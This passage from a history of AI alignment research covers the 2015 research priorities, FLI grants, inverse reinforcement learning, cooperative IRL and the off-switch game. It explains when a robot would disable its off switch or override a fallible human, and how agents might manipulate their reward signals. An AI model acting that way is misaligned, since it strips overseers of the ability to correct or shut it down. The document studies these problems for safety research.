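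Russell and colleagues illustrated a wrong requirement with an example from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, a vacuum robot that dumps out its dirt and collects it again. They also allowed for an intermediate case, in which meeting the requirement ψ does harm only because the assumption φ is false, and the robot fits that description too. If the engineer assumed that dirt stays in the bag, then collecting as much dirt as possible is a good way to get a clean floor, and the robot's ability to empty the bag breaks the assumption. Whether the objective or the assumption about the world was wrong depends on what the engineer wrote down. This matters more as machines improve, because a more capable machine can take more actions and so has more ways to break an unstated assumption.

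The authors added that nobody can verify the specification itself. "Beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definitions, so there is no straightforward way to prove that a system that satisfies ψ will behave as people want. This seems to conflict with Russell's call, two months earlier, for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". The two positions are compatible if Russell meant the kind of theorem he hoped for in San Juan, about a machine that learns what people want. The theorem's assumptions about human behaviour would be part of φ, and if they were false, the theorem would guarantee nothing, like the one about red lights.

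In its short-term priorities, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" treated validity partly as a question of ethics, in the everyday sense of moral values. Engineers have to decide what "good behavior" means in each domain. The paper cited Wallach and Allen's point that a moral theory is no use to a car that cannot compute its verdict before it has to brake. Engineers may therefore need simplified rules that need less computation, and ethicists as well as computer scientists to write them.

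### The paragraph on values

The long-term section on validity ends with a paragraph on values, which follows one on whether a machine's learned version of a human concept will hold up in radically new situations and another on unsolved problems in logic and decision theory.

Russell and colleagues expected that people would eventually want powerful agents that act on their own in many domains. Machine ethicists wrote rules for one domain at a time, but Russell and colleagues doubted that anyone could write out human preferences explicitly for every domain. They concluded that "aligning" the values of powerful systems with "our own values and preferences" would therefore be difficult.

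The research priorities document gives the example of a utility function that covers an entire body of law. It says that even a literal translation of the law into such a function is far beyond anyone's ability, and would work badly anyway because lawmakers expect people to apply the law flexibly, case by case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule against vehicles in a park shows the difficulty. A utility function that subtracts 100 for every vehicle in the park also subtracts 100 for an ambulance on its way to a heart attack. A programmer can add an exception for ambulances, but will then need others for fire engines, toy cars and the tank on the war memorial. Law is a favourable case, since professional drafters have worked on it for centuries and nobody has tried to codify friendship in the same detail.

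The example is strong evidence against writing the rules by hand, but weaker evidence that machines will fail to grasp them. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, can now discuss the ambulance sensibly although nobody programmed the exception. This does not show that they would reliably act on it.

An engineer can reward a machine for results that people like without defining what they like. But the authors expected "an effect similar to Goodhart's Law" in very capable and general systems, with agents manipulating or taking control of their own reward signals. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Controlling the reward signal is worse than the vacuum robot's trick, because that robot still picks up dirt for its points. An agent that controls its signal can just raise the number,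 as Omohundro's chess robot could with its win counter.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" called for research on systems that "learn or acquire values at run-time", meaning while they operate. It suggested inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from behaviour, but said only that this "may offer a viable approach". It also mentioned methods that assume a different model of how people think, and methods that imitate the way humans acquire ethical values. It added that more capable systems might make harder methods possible, and cited Bostrom's survey of ways to specify goals indirectly, which include Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

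The weakest step is from manipulated rewards to learned values. A machine that learns from what people do can also influence what they do, so it may be able to tamper with its evidence much as it could tamper with its reward. Dewey's value learner had this weakness, which the paragraph doesn't discuss. The paragraph also mixes the two senses of "values" without distinguishing them. Inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to recover "preferences", while the proposal to imitate human moral development is about "ethical values".

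The quotation marks around "aligning" suggest that the authors regarded the word as new or borrowed. It was probably borrowed, since they cited two 2014 MIRI reports at that point, *The Value Learning Problem* by Nate Soares and *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. For inverse reinforcement learning they cited Russell's own papers of 1998 and 2000, so the paragraph combines MIRI's statement of the problem with Russell's preferred method. The phrase "value alignment problem" does not appear, although Russell had used it in November 2014.

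"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discussed machines that resist correction in its section on control, separately from validity. It used MIRI's word "corrigible" for systems that do not try to avoid being switched off or given a new purpose, and suggested that researchers might design utility functions with this property. In this scheme, a machine with the wrong objective has failed at validity, and if it also prevents its owner from changing the objective, it has failed at control. Success at either would reduce the damage from failure at the other.

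### What changed before the magazine version

*AI Magazine*, published by Dietterich's association, printed a revised version in December 2015, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) put it online the following February as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The revision keeps the four headings and most of the sentences. It adds a question about whether autonomous weapons would appeal to oppressors and terrorists, and changes the paragraph on values in two places.

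The January text describes the person whom the machine observes as "a reinforcement learner itself", while the magazine version describes a "rational or nearly rational actor". A reinforcement learner is still learning which actions bring reward, so its choices can be poor evidence of its preferences, as when a newcomer to a city eats at three bad restaurants. A rational actor chooses well given what he or she knows, so each choice is evidence of a preference. The new wording makes the inference easier to understand, but it is also a stronger claim about people. The word "nearly" has to cover everything from a slip of the tongue to an addiction, and Russell and colleagues did not say how a machine should tell a mistake from a preference.

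The other change is in the example about law. The January version said that people apply the law flexibly. The magazine version adds that these people presumably "already embody the background value systems that artificial agents may lack". This is a better argument, because a machine could be flexible in the wrong ways. The judge lets the ambulance through because she knows what parks and ambulances are for. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2004 about short moral codes.

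The ending also changed. The January document ends with the hope that AI will remain robust and beneficial, "and aligned with human interests". The article ends with a reply to unnamed people who had called the agenda "anti-AI", a description the authors "vigorously contest". They wrote that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that their work has beneficial effects. The new ending dropped the only use of "aligned" without quotation marks, so the body of the article contains only "aligning", in quotation marks. There is no evidence that the authors removed the word on purpose, but they were writing for their own profession and evidently thought it was more important to reassure its members than to give them terminology.

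### What the 2015 grants paid for

The signatures impressed Elon Musk, who promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute opened a first grant competition in January 2015, with initial proposals due on 1 March. The call, *Grants RFP Overview* (Future of Life Institute, 2015; web copy dated December), listed verification, validity, security and control as example topics in computer science, in nearly the same words as the priorities document. It does not mention learning or aligning values, so applicants had to find that idea in the priorities document, to which the institute referred them. The institute gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI came to greatly exceed its current abilities.

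Tegmark led the institute, and Russell won a grant from the programme. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later hired Dewey, described him as "highly involved" in administering the competition. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought the good proposals deserved more money than was available.

On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced grants to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* put the total at about $7 million, while its later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge. Four grants for conferences and education totalled just under $450,000. The other 32 funded research projects on subjects from financial markets to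 the verification of aircraft software. By a generous count, eight of the 32 concerned learning human values or aligning machines with them.

Russell's project *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, which the Future of Life Institute lists with a recommended grant of $342,727, shows most clearly what he then meant by the term. ("Metareasoning" is reasoning about how long to go on reasoning.) Russell wanted machines to infer people's preferences from observation, as people do with one another, while allowing for human limitations. He pointed out that a machine should not conclude that humanity doesn't care about cancer because it hasn't cured it, as an observer would if it assumed that people are fully rational and fully capable. He also planned to work out how the loss to people depends jointly on how well a machine's objective matches their values and how good the machine is at making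 decisions. The dam table in the previous section shows this relationship for one simple case. He planned to rely mainly on a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning.

Owain Evans of Oxford focused on human error. The Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values* lists $227,212 for his project, which started from the fact that existing algorithms assume people choose optimally. In practice, people procrastinate and plan worse routes than Google Maps does. Evans proposed algorithms that allow for such failings, and he planned to compare what they inferred with people's own judgements about their preferences. This partly answers the problem of the midnight coffee, but it depends on people knowing what they want. He also planned to ask whether the method could ever capture "the entirety of human values", a question the priorities document had not addressed.

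Several other teams used "values" in the moral sense. Vincent Conitzer's group planned a system that would make moral judgements using features such as rights, family roles and promises, identified from moral philosophy, surveys and machine learning. Francesca Rossi proposed to build moral values and ethical principles into systems in which people and machines make decisions together. Daniel Weld wanted planning software that could recognise harmful side effects and would not knowingly violate a set of social norms. Kaj Sotala, whose grant was $20,000 (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*), wanted to find out whether neural networks could acquire moral concepts as people do. These projects are closer to machine ethics than to Russell's coffee-making robot. If Evans's algorithm worked perfectly, it would learn a spiteful person's spite as one of their values, while Conitzer's system would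 be expected to judge that spite wrong.

Two projects on the list were more about controlling a machine than about values in either sense. Fallenstein, at MIRI, planned to develop simplified mathematical models of agents that do not resist when their programmers try to correct their goals. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, proposed a system that does what its human operator would have done in its place. Nobody has to state a goal for such a system, but it could predict the operator wrongly, and some questions might be too complex for an unaided person to judge.

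Outside these eight, Long Ouyang took the word "valid" in his project almost directly from the priorities. He studied programs that write other programs from a user's short description. If the user asks for a word that starts with "a", such a program may return just "a". This answer is a fair example of the validity problem because it meets the requirement but is useless. Ouyang hoped to borrow from linguistics, where researchers study how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

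The vocabulary was changing while the grants were under way. Fallenstein's summary refers to "this AI alignment problem". Anna Salamon, who won one of the education grants, attributed the phrase "AI alignment problem" to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), though it occurs in neither the letter nor the priorities document. The *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) grouped the projects of Russell, Evans and Christiano together as attempts to make machines act in accordance with human values. Krakovna (2017), one of the institute's founders, put the same three projects under the heading "Value learning" in her slides, *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, although Christiano's 2015 summary had not mentioned values.

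## How did Berkeley researchers turn the problem into learning a reward function?

The cooperative method in Russell's grant proposal grew out of a tool he had devised 17 years earlier for other purposes. Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to find the reward function that would explain observed behaviour, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on computational learning theory.

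Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first methods for solving it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They had two uses in mind, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares IRL with economists' methods for inferring preferences from choices. Scientists who model human and animal learning as reinforcement learning need to know what reward the learner is pursuing, and engineers may find it easier to let a machine watch an expert than to write the reward themselves. The Gradient's 2018 introduction to the subject, *Learning from humans*, gives the example of driving, where a programmer would otherwise have to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Neither use concerned machines that resist their owners.

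### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Ng and Russell worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Such a model has a list of states, a list of actions, and a table of probabilities for where each action leads from each state. It also has a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes a later reward worth a little less than an immediate one. Suppose a person always takes action *a*₁. Ng and Russell proved that this behaviour is optimal exactly when the rewards *R*, listed state by state, satisfy the following condition for every other action *a*:

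$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\succeq\; 0$$

*P*ₐ is the table of probabilities for action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The product from the inverse onwards is the total reward the person can expect from each state if she carries on as before. The bracket on the left compares the states that *a*₁ leads to with the states that *a* leads to. The condition holds when she could never gain by switching to another action.

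Take a flat with two rooms. Every minute a woman can go to the kitchen or to the study, and she always goes to the kitchen. The matrices then cancel, and all that remains is

$$R(\text{kitchen}) \ge R(\text{study})$$

Rewards of 10 and 0 satisfy this, and so do 1 and 0.99. Zero for both rooms also satisfies it, because every way of behaving is then equally good. For the same reason, a reward of zero everywhere is a solution to every IRL problem, whatever the person does.

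The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes this "degeneracy" as a key issue, and Ng and Russell handled it with rules of thumb. They looked for the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the next best by the widest margin. They also limited the size of rewards and penalised large ones to keep the answer simple. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is mild, these rules give the kitchen 1 and the study −1, even though nothing the woman did shows that she dislikes the study.

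For some purposes this doesn't matter. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that a robot can match an expert's performance without knowing which candidate reward is the true one, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the robot collects the same amount of each feature as the expert. It can matter when the robot has to act in a situation the expert never faced. If the kitchen door jams, and clearing it subtracts 5 points, a robot that has settled on 10 and 0 will clear it, but one that has settled on 1 and 0.99 will leave her in the study.

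Observing an agent in varied environments helps identify its reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) starts from the fact that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward, so it lets the learner choose several environments and watch the same agent in each. For example, someone who chooses the study for certain over a coin flip between the kitchen and the cellar reveals something about how much better she finds the kitchen, which she could not reveal by walking into it. The guarantee covers only agents whose reward is not constant, because an agent that is indifferent to every outcome may behave in any way, including exactly like one that prefers kitchens.

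### A game with one reward function and two players

Russell connected inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with safety in 2014. He told Quanta Magazine that he was on the Paris metro that year when it struck him that AI should aim for the overall quality of human experience. He then wondered how a machine could know what that was. A few months later he talked to Bostrom at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, and realised that a machine unsure of what people prefer could use some kind of IRL to find out.

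In June 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a formal definition of the value alignment problem as a game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his co-authors were Russell and two Berkeley roboticists, Anca Dragan and Abbeel.

The Berkeley researchers began with the obvious plan, in which a robot watches a person, learns her reward function and then maximises it. One flaw, as in Russell's coffee story, is that the robot would end up wanting coffee for itself. The remedy is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximising the reward *for the human*, so that what it learns changes only its estimate of what is good for her.

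The other, less obvious flaw is that IRL assumes the person is doing the task as well as she can, as if nobody were watching. But someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot teaches it little. The robot would learn more if she showed it where the spare beans are and explained what happens to a pot left on the hotplate, and if it asked what the button with the steam symbol is for. None of this fits into standard IRL, where the person acts and the robot only watches.

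The game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), has two players, a human **H** and a robot **R**. Written out, it consists of

$$\langle\, \mathcal S,\ \{\mathcal A^H,\mathcal A^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \,\rangle$$

The game between the human and the robot consists of the states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probabilities *T* of moving from state to state, a set Θ of possible preferences, a reward function *R* that depends on those preferences, a starting distribution *P*₀ and a discount factor. It starts with a state and a value θ drawn from *P*₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how likely each value was. In each round both choose an action, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ).

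The human and the robot receive identical payoffs, so neither needs a separate instruction to teach or to learn. The human teaches because a better-informed robot will earn her more reward, and the robot learns for the same reason. In Russell's slides of January 2015, the designer still had to find reward functions for the players that would lead to a good equilibrium. By 2016 the robot's reward function was set in advance to be the same as the human's, and the robot only lacked full information about it.

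Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrasted this with the economists' principal-agent problem, in which the agent has desires of its own. They argued that a robot has none, so misalignment comes "entirely from the information asymmetry", because people who could write down the right reward function could program it in. This assumes that engineers can install the objective "maximise whatever θ turns out to be" and that it will stay installed. For a system that acquires its behaviour through training, installing that objective may be as hard as any other step.

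### From a two-player game to a planning problem

Finding the best pair of strategies for two players with different information is NEXP-complete in general, and known algorithms for such problems take time that grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that CIRL games are easier, because the only private information is θ.

Their proof replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator who does not know θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives the human a complete rule, such as "make staples if you prefer staples, and paperclips if you prefer paperclips", and tells the robot what to do. The coordinator then sees what the human did and updates the probabilities of the different θ. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which one decision-maker has to plan without seeing the full state, like a doctor choosing tests and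 treatments for an illness she cannot observe directly. Here the full state is the state of the world together with θ. The robot can therefore play optimally using only the current state of the world and its current probabilities for θ, without keeping a history of everything the human has done.

The reduced problem is still large. A human with 3 possible actions and 3 possible values of θ has 27 possible rules, and with 10 values of θ she has 59,049. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged a practical gap, since the best pair of strategies assumes that the two players agreed on everything before the human learned θ, but nobody can program the human.

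### Why an expert is a poor teacher

In the paper's example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the human cares about paperclips compared with staples, and a batch of *p* paperclips and *q* staples is worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*. The human goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely.

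The robot acts last and can't learn anything more, so it should act as if θ were the average of its remaining guesses. Fifty paperclips and 50 staples are together worth 50 whatever θ is. Ninety staples are worth 90(1 − θ), which is more than 50 only if θ is below 4/9, and 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ is above 5/9. So the robot should make 50 of each whenever its average guess is between 4/9 and 5/9.

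A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. If she acts as an expert, she maximises the value of her own two items by making two staples. A robot that expects expert behaviour then concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she is indifferent.

| What she makes | Worth to her | Robot's estimate of θ | What the robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
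|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) in total, and the mixed batches are worth 51, so the mixed batches are better once θ exceeds 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry, they stop being better than making only paperclips at 51/92, about 0.554. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

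The result shows that optimal behaviour is not always optimal teaching, but the gain in this example is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because only the few people with θ near the middle gain. The paper concludes that users who know a robot is learning from them have a reason to behave differently from the way an IRL algorithm expects, so a designer who assumes they will simply act as experts has the wrong model of the user.

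Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which a robot moved around a grid. Each square's reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known point, with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. For the first half of the time, a simulated human steered while the robot observed. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone, using a standard algorithm, maximum-entropy IRL, to estimate the weights.

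One kind of simulated human steered so as to collect the most reward. The other chose its path τ by a rule that also valued teaching:

$$\tau^H = \arg\max_\tau\ \phi(\tau)^\top\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalizes differences between the path's features, φ(τ), and the features the robot would expect, on average, from someone with weights θ. The constant η sets how much reward the human will give up to teach the robot. In the paper's illustration, the teacher visits both good areas on the map, while the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that spot is.

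The researchers drew 500 sets of weights and tested both kinds of human on each. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of the weights instead of the true ones. Robots that learned from the teaching human had lower regret than those that learned from the expert, and they recovered the rewards more accurately on two other measures. These differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001). On the two accuracy measures, the gap was wider with 3 features than with 10, which the researchers took as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach. In a follow-up, they varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest in the middle of the range, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching, and one that expects perfection cannot tell apart the many reward functions that share the same best path.

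The experiment had no human participants. The simulated teacher was programmed with the true numerical weights and with how the robot would interpret its path. The results therefore show that teaching helps when the teacher understands the learner, but they give no evidence that people would teach a household robot this way.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, points to the same weakness. It credits CIRL with important insights but notes that an efficient solution might be for the user to transmit θ to the machine, after which both would run ordinary reinforcement learning. The game assumes that people know θ as a number they could transmit, which in practice they don't.

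Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended their paper with Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine. They suggested putting in no specific purpose and designing machines that would "provably converge to the right purpose". Their design still requires the designer to supply the set of possible preferences Θ, the starting probabilities and the robot's model of how people act. Θ contains only fixed preferences, and Russell later told Quanta Magazine that the two main challenges for the approach were that preferences change and that people are far from rational.

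### People who don't choose what they want

Owain Evans had a grant to work on human error from the programme that also funded Russell. The first substantial result was *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), which modelled people who hold false beliefs and people whose preferences shift as a temptation gets closer.

Suppose a man sets off for a salad bar five minutes away, and his route passes a doughnut shop after three minutes. The salad is worth 10 to him when he gets it, and a doughnut is worth 6. He divides each reward by one plus the delay in minutes, a pattern that psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. At his front door, the salad scores 10/6 = 1.67 and the doughnut 6/4 = 1.5, so he heads for the salad. When he reaches the doughnut shop, the doughnut scores 6 and the salad 10/3 = 3.3, so he now prefers the doughnut and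 goes in.

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that assumes good choices will conclude that a man who buys a doughnut instead of a salad likes doughnuts more. If another doughnut shop is nearer his house, though, that explanation seems odd, since he would have gone there if he had wanted a doughnut all along. Evans and his colleagues wrote programs that infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together, so that such a detour counts as evidence of temptation. They then showed human participants the same choices and asked them to judge what the person wanted. Like the program, the participants attributed many choices to systematic mistakes, and they seemed to allow for those mistakes when inferring preferences.

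This is decent evidence that IRL can account for human failings and that the result resembles ordinary human judgement. However, the researchers had decided in advance which failings to look for. A participant who thinks "he gave in to temptation" is also relying on prior knowledge.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2017) showed how much depends on that prior knowledge. They treated behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a planning method that turns rewards into actions. The person who drinks coffee at midnight may want coffee and be good at getting what he wants. He may hate coffee and be so bad at getting what he wants that he always does the opposite. Or he may care about nothing and simply drink coffee. All three explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so watching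 him in more environments, which helps with the two-room problem, does not help here.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help a learner reject the second and third explanations, even though they seem silly. A full account of what a real person wants and all the ways he falls short of it is complicated, and the silly explanations can be just as simple or simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a learner also needs normative assumptions, claims about what counts as a mistake, which it cannot get from behaviour alone.

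The argument is sound within its scope, and it makes a purely observational version of Russell's programme untenable. It is less damaging to a version in which designers supply some assumptions, as Evans and his colleagues did, and as people mostly do to understand one another. It is harder to say how good the assumptions have to be, and later results are mixed. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* showed that a very mild error in the model of how people behave can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Yet *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) describes a restricted setting, yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, in which a learner can recover exactly how people trade off two kinds of mistake, even if they choose imperfectly. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella reveals more about how much she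 minds getting wet when the chance of rain is 30 per cent than when the forecast is certain.

### The off-switch game

In 1951 Alan Turing suggested in a radio talk that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Omohundro's argument implies that a capable machine would prevent people from doing this. In November 2016 the same four Berkeley researchers used their cooperative game to work out when a machine would let people turn it off.

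In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot with three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can announce its intended action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. Acting produces some utility *U* for the human, which may be negative, and switching off produces 0. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but does not know *U*.

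An invented example shows why waiting can be best. A robot assigns probability 0.6 to its plan being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits for a human who always judges correctly, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the expected value is 6 + 0 = 6. The human's information raises the expected value by 4, which gives the robot a reason to leave the switch alone even without a built-in tendency to obey.

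In general the incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb E[U],\,0\}$$

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead when its true value is *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and that it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad. They compared this with a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

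The result depends on the human's choice being tied to the value of the plan. If she presses the switch at random half the time, the robot earns 1 on average by waiting and 2 by acting, so it has a reason to disable the switch, just as it has a reason to protect itself from lightning. The result also depends on the robot being uncertain about *U*. A robot that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn from her choice, and it will always be willing to wait only if she is perfectly rational.

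Real humans make mistakes. Suppose the human in the example judges wrongly with probability *p*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6\,(1-p)\,(10) + 0.4\,p\,(-10) = 6 - 10p$$

This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when *p* = 0.4. With a more fallible human than that, the robot does better by her own standards if it ignores her. The threshold moves as the robot becomes more confident:

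| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the robot defers only while the human's chance of misjudging the plan is smaller than its own chance of being wrong about it. That is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But the robot's incentive to accept correction also shrinks as it learns, and a robot with too much confidence loses that incentive altogether.

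The paper has a more realistic model of error, in which people rarely get important decisions wrong and often get trivial ones wrong. The human allows a plan with probability

$$\pi(U;\beta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 2, she wrongly stops a plan worth 10 less than 1 per cent of the time, and a plan worth 1 about 38 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait becomes

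$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ is how sharply her decision responds to the value of the plan, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on the plan's value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

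The paper argues against making robots as uncertain as possible. In its simulation, a designer builds robots for a population of unknown customers. The robots were most valuable when their uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made them more willing to wait for human oversight but less useful, and the loss was larger when they had more actions to choose from.

Popular accounts tend to drop the conditions. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had proved that a robot will generally let the human decide unless it is completely certain what she would do. This is true if she is rational, but a robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan will go ahead without her if she errs one time in ten. Later analyses include the conditions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and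 the human's irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the human sends the robot signals about her preferences, proves that uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone when the human is only partly rational. Uncertainty is not sufficient, as the table shows.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot could learn about *U* in another way, it might disable the switch first, collect the information and then decide for itself.

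Ryan Carey found a more basic problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). He constructed cases showing that a robot can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command if the programmers made an error in its set of possible reward functions. The invented plan, for example, has a true value of −10. If the programmers allowed only for values of +2 and +10, the robot would think that stopping could never be right, and it could explain the human's reaching for the switch only as a mistake.

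The off switch is supposed to protect people from errors in the robot's objective, but in Carey's cases such an error disables it. The Berkeley result holds when the robot is uncertain but the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Carey thought researchers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. They could assume, for instance, that one small, verified module works, instead of assuming that the whole prior distribution is right. He also described difficulties with simple ways of doing this. Broad uncertainty can still help, because it makes a robot less likely to have left out the truth, but his argument shows that people can't rely on the off-switch theorem as the final safeguard. His cases resemble those in MIRI's work on corrigibility.

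### A centre at Berkeley, and larger games

By the time "The Off-Switch Game" appeared, this research had a centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), under Russell. CHAI dates its launch to 29 August 2016. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre. Its stated reason was that an academic centre could help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter.

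TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from another Berkeley research project, lists Abbeel, Dragan and the Berkeley cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths as co-investigators, along with Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern of Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja of Michigan. It also mentions further funding from the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Conn (2016) announced for the institute that the centre would focus on value alignment, which she explained as training systems to understand "what a human really wants".

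In one set of slides, Russell condensed the approach into "three simple ideas": the robot's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. His 2019 book keeps the three ideas but replaces "values" with "preferences", which fits his regret about the older word. The cooperative game has only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left groups of people with competing objectives to later work.

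Much of that later work tried to make the games larger and the humans in them more realistic. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) added cognitive science models of how people teach and how learners interpret a teacher. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues addressed the rapid growth in the number of rules that the imaginary coordinator must consider. Because the human knows θ as well as everything the robot knows, they could solve a game with exponentially less computation and without assuming that the human is rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the simulated human still taught, and the robot did better when it treated the human's actions as teaching.

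Researchers now usually call these "assistance games". Alan Fern and colleagues had earlier studied how a digital assistant could infer a user's hidden goal and help with it, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits them with introducing such games. Their version treated the user as part of the environment, so the user had no reason to teach the assistant.

"AssistanceZero" is the largest attempt so far to make the idea work. Its assistant helps a person build structures in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft, without being told which structure the person has in mind. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas the 2016 grid experiment used three or ten weights. The assistant plans ahead as the game-playing program AlphaZero does, and its neural network predicts the person's next actions and the reward. It did better than assistants trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or imitation,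 and in a study with human participants it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

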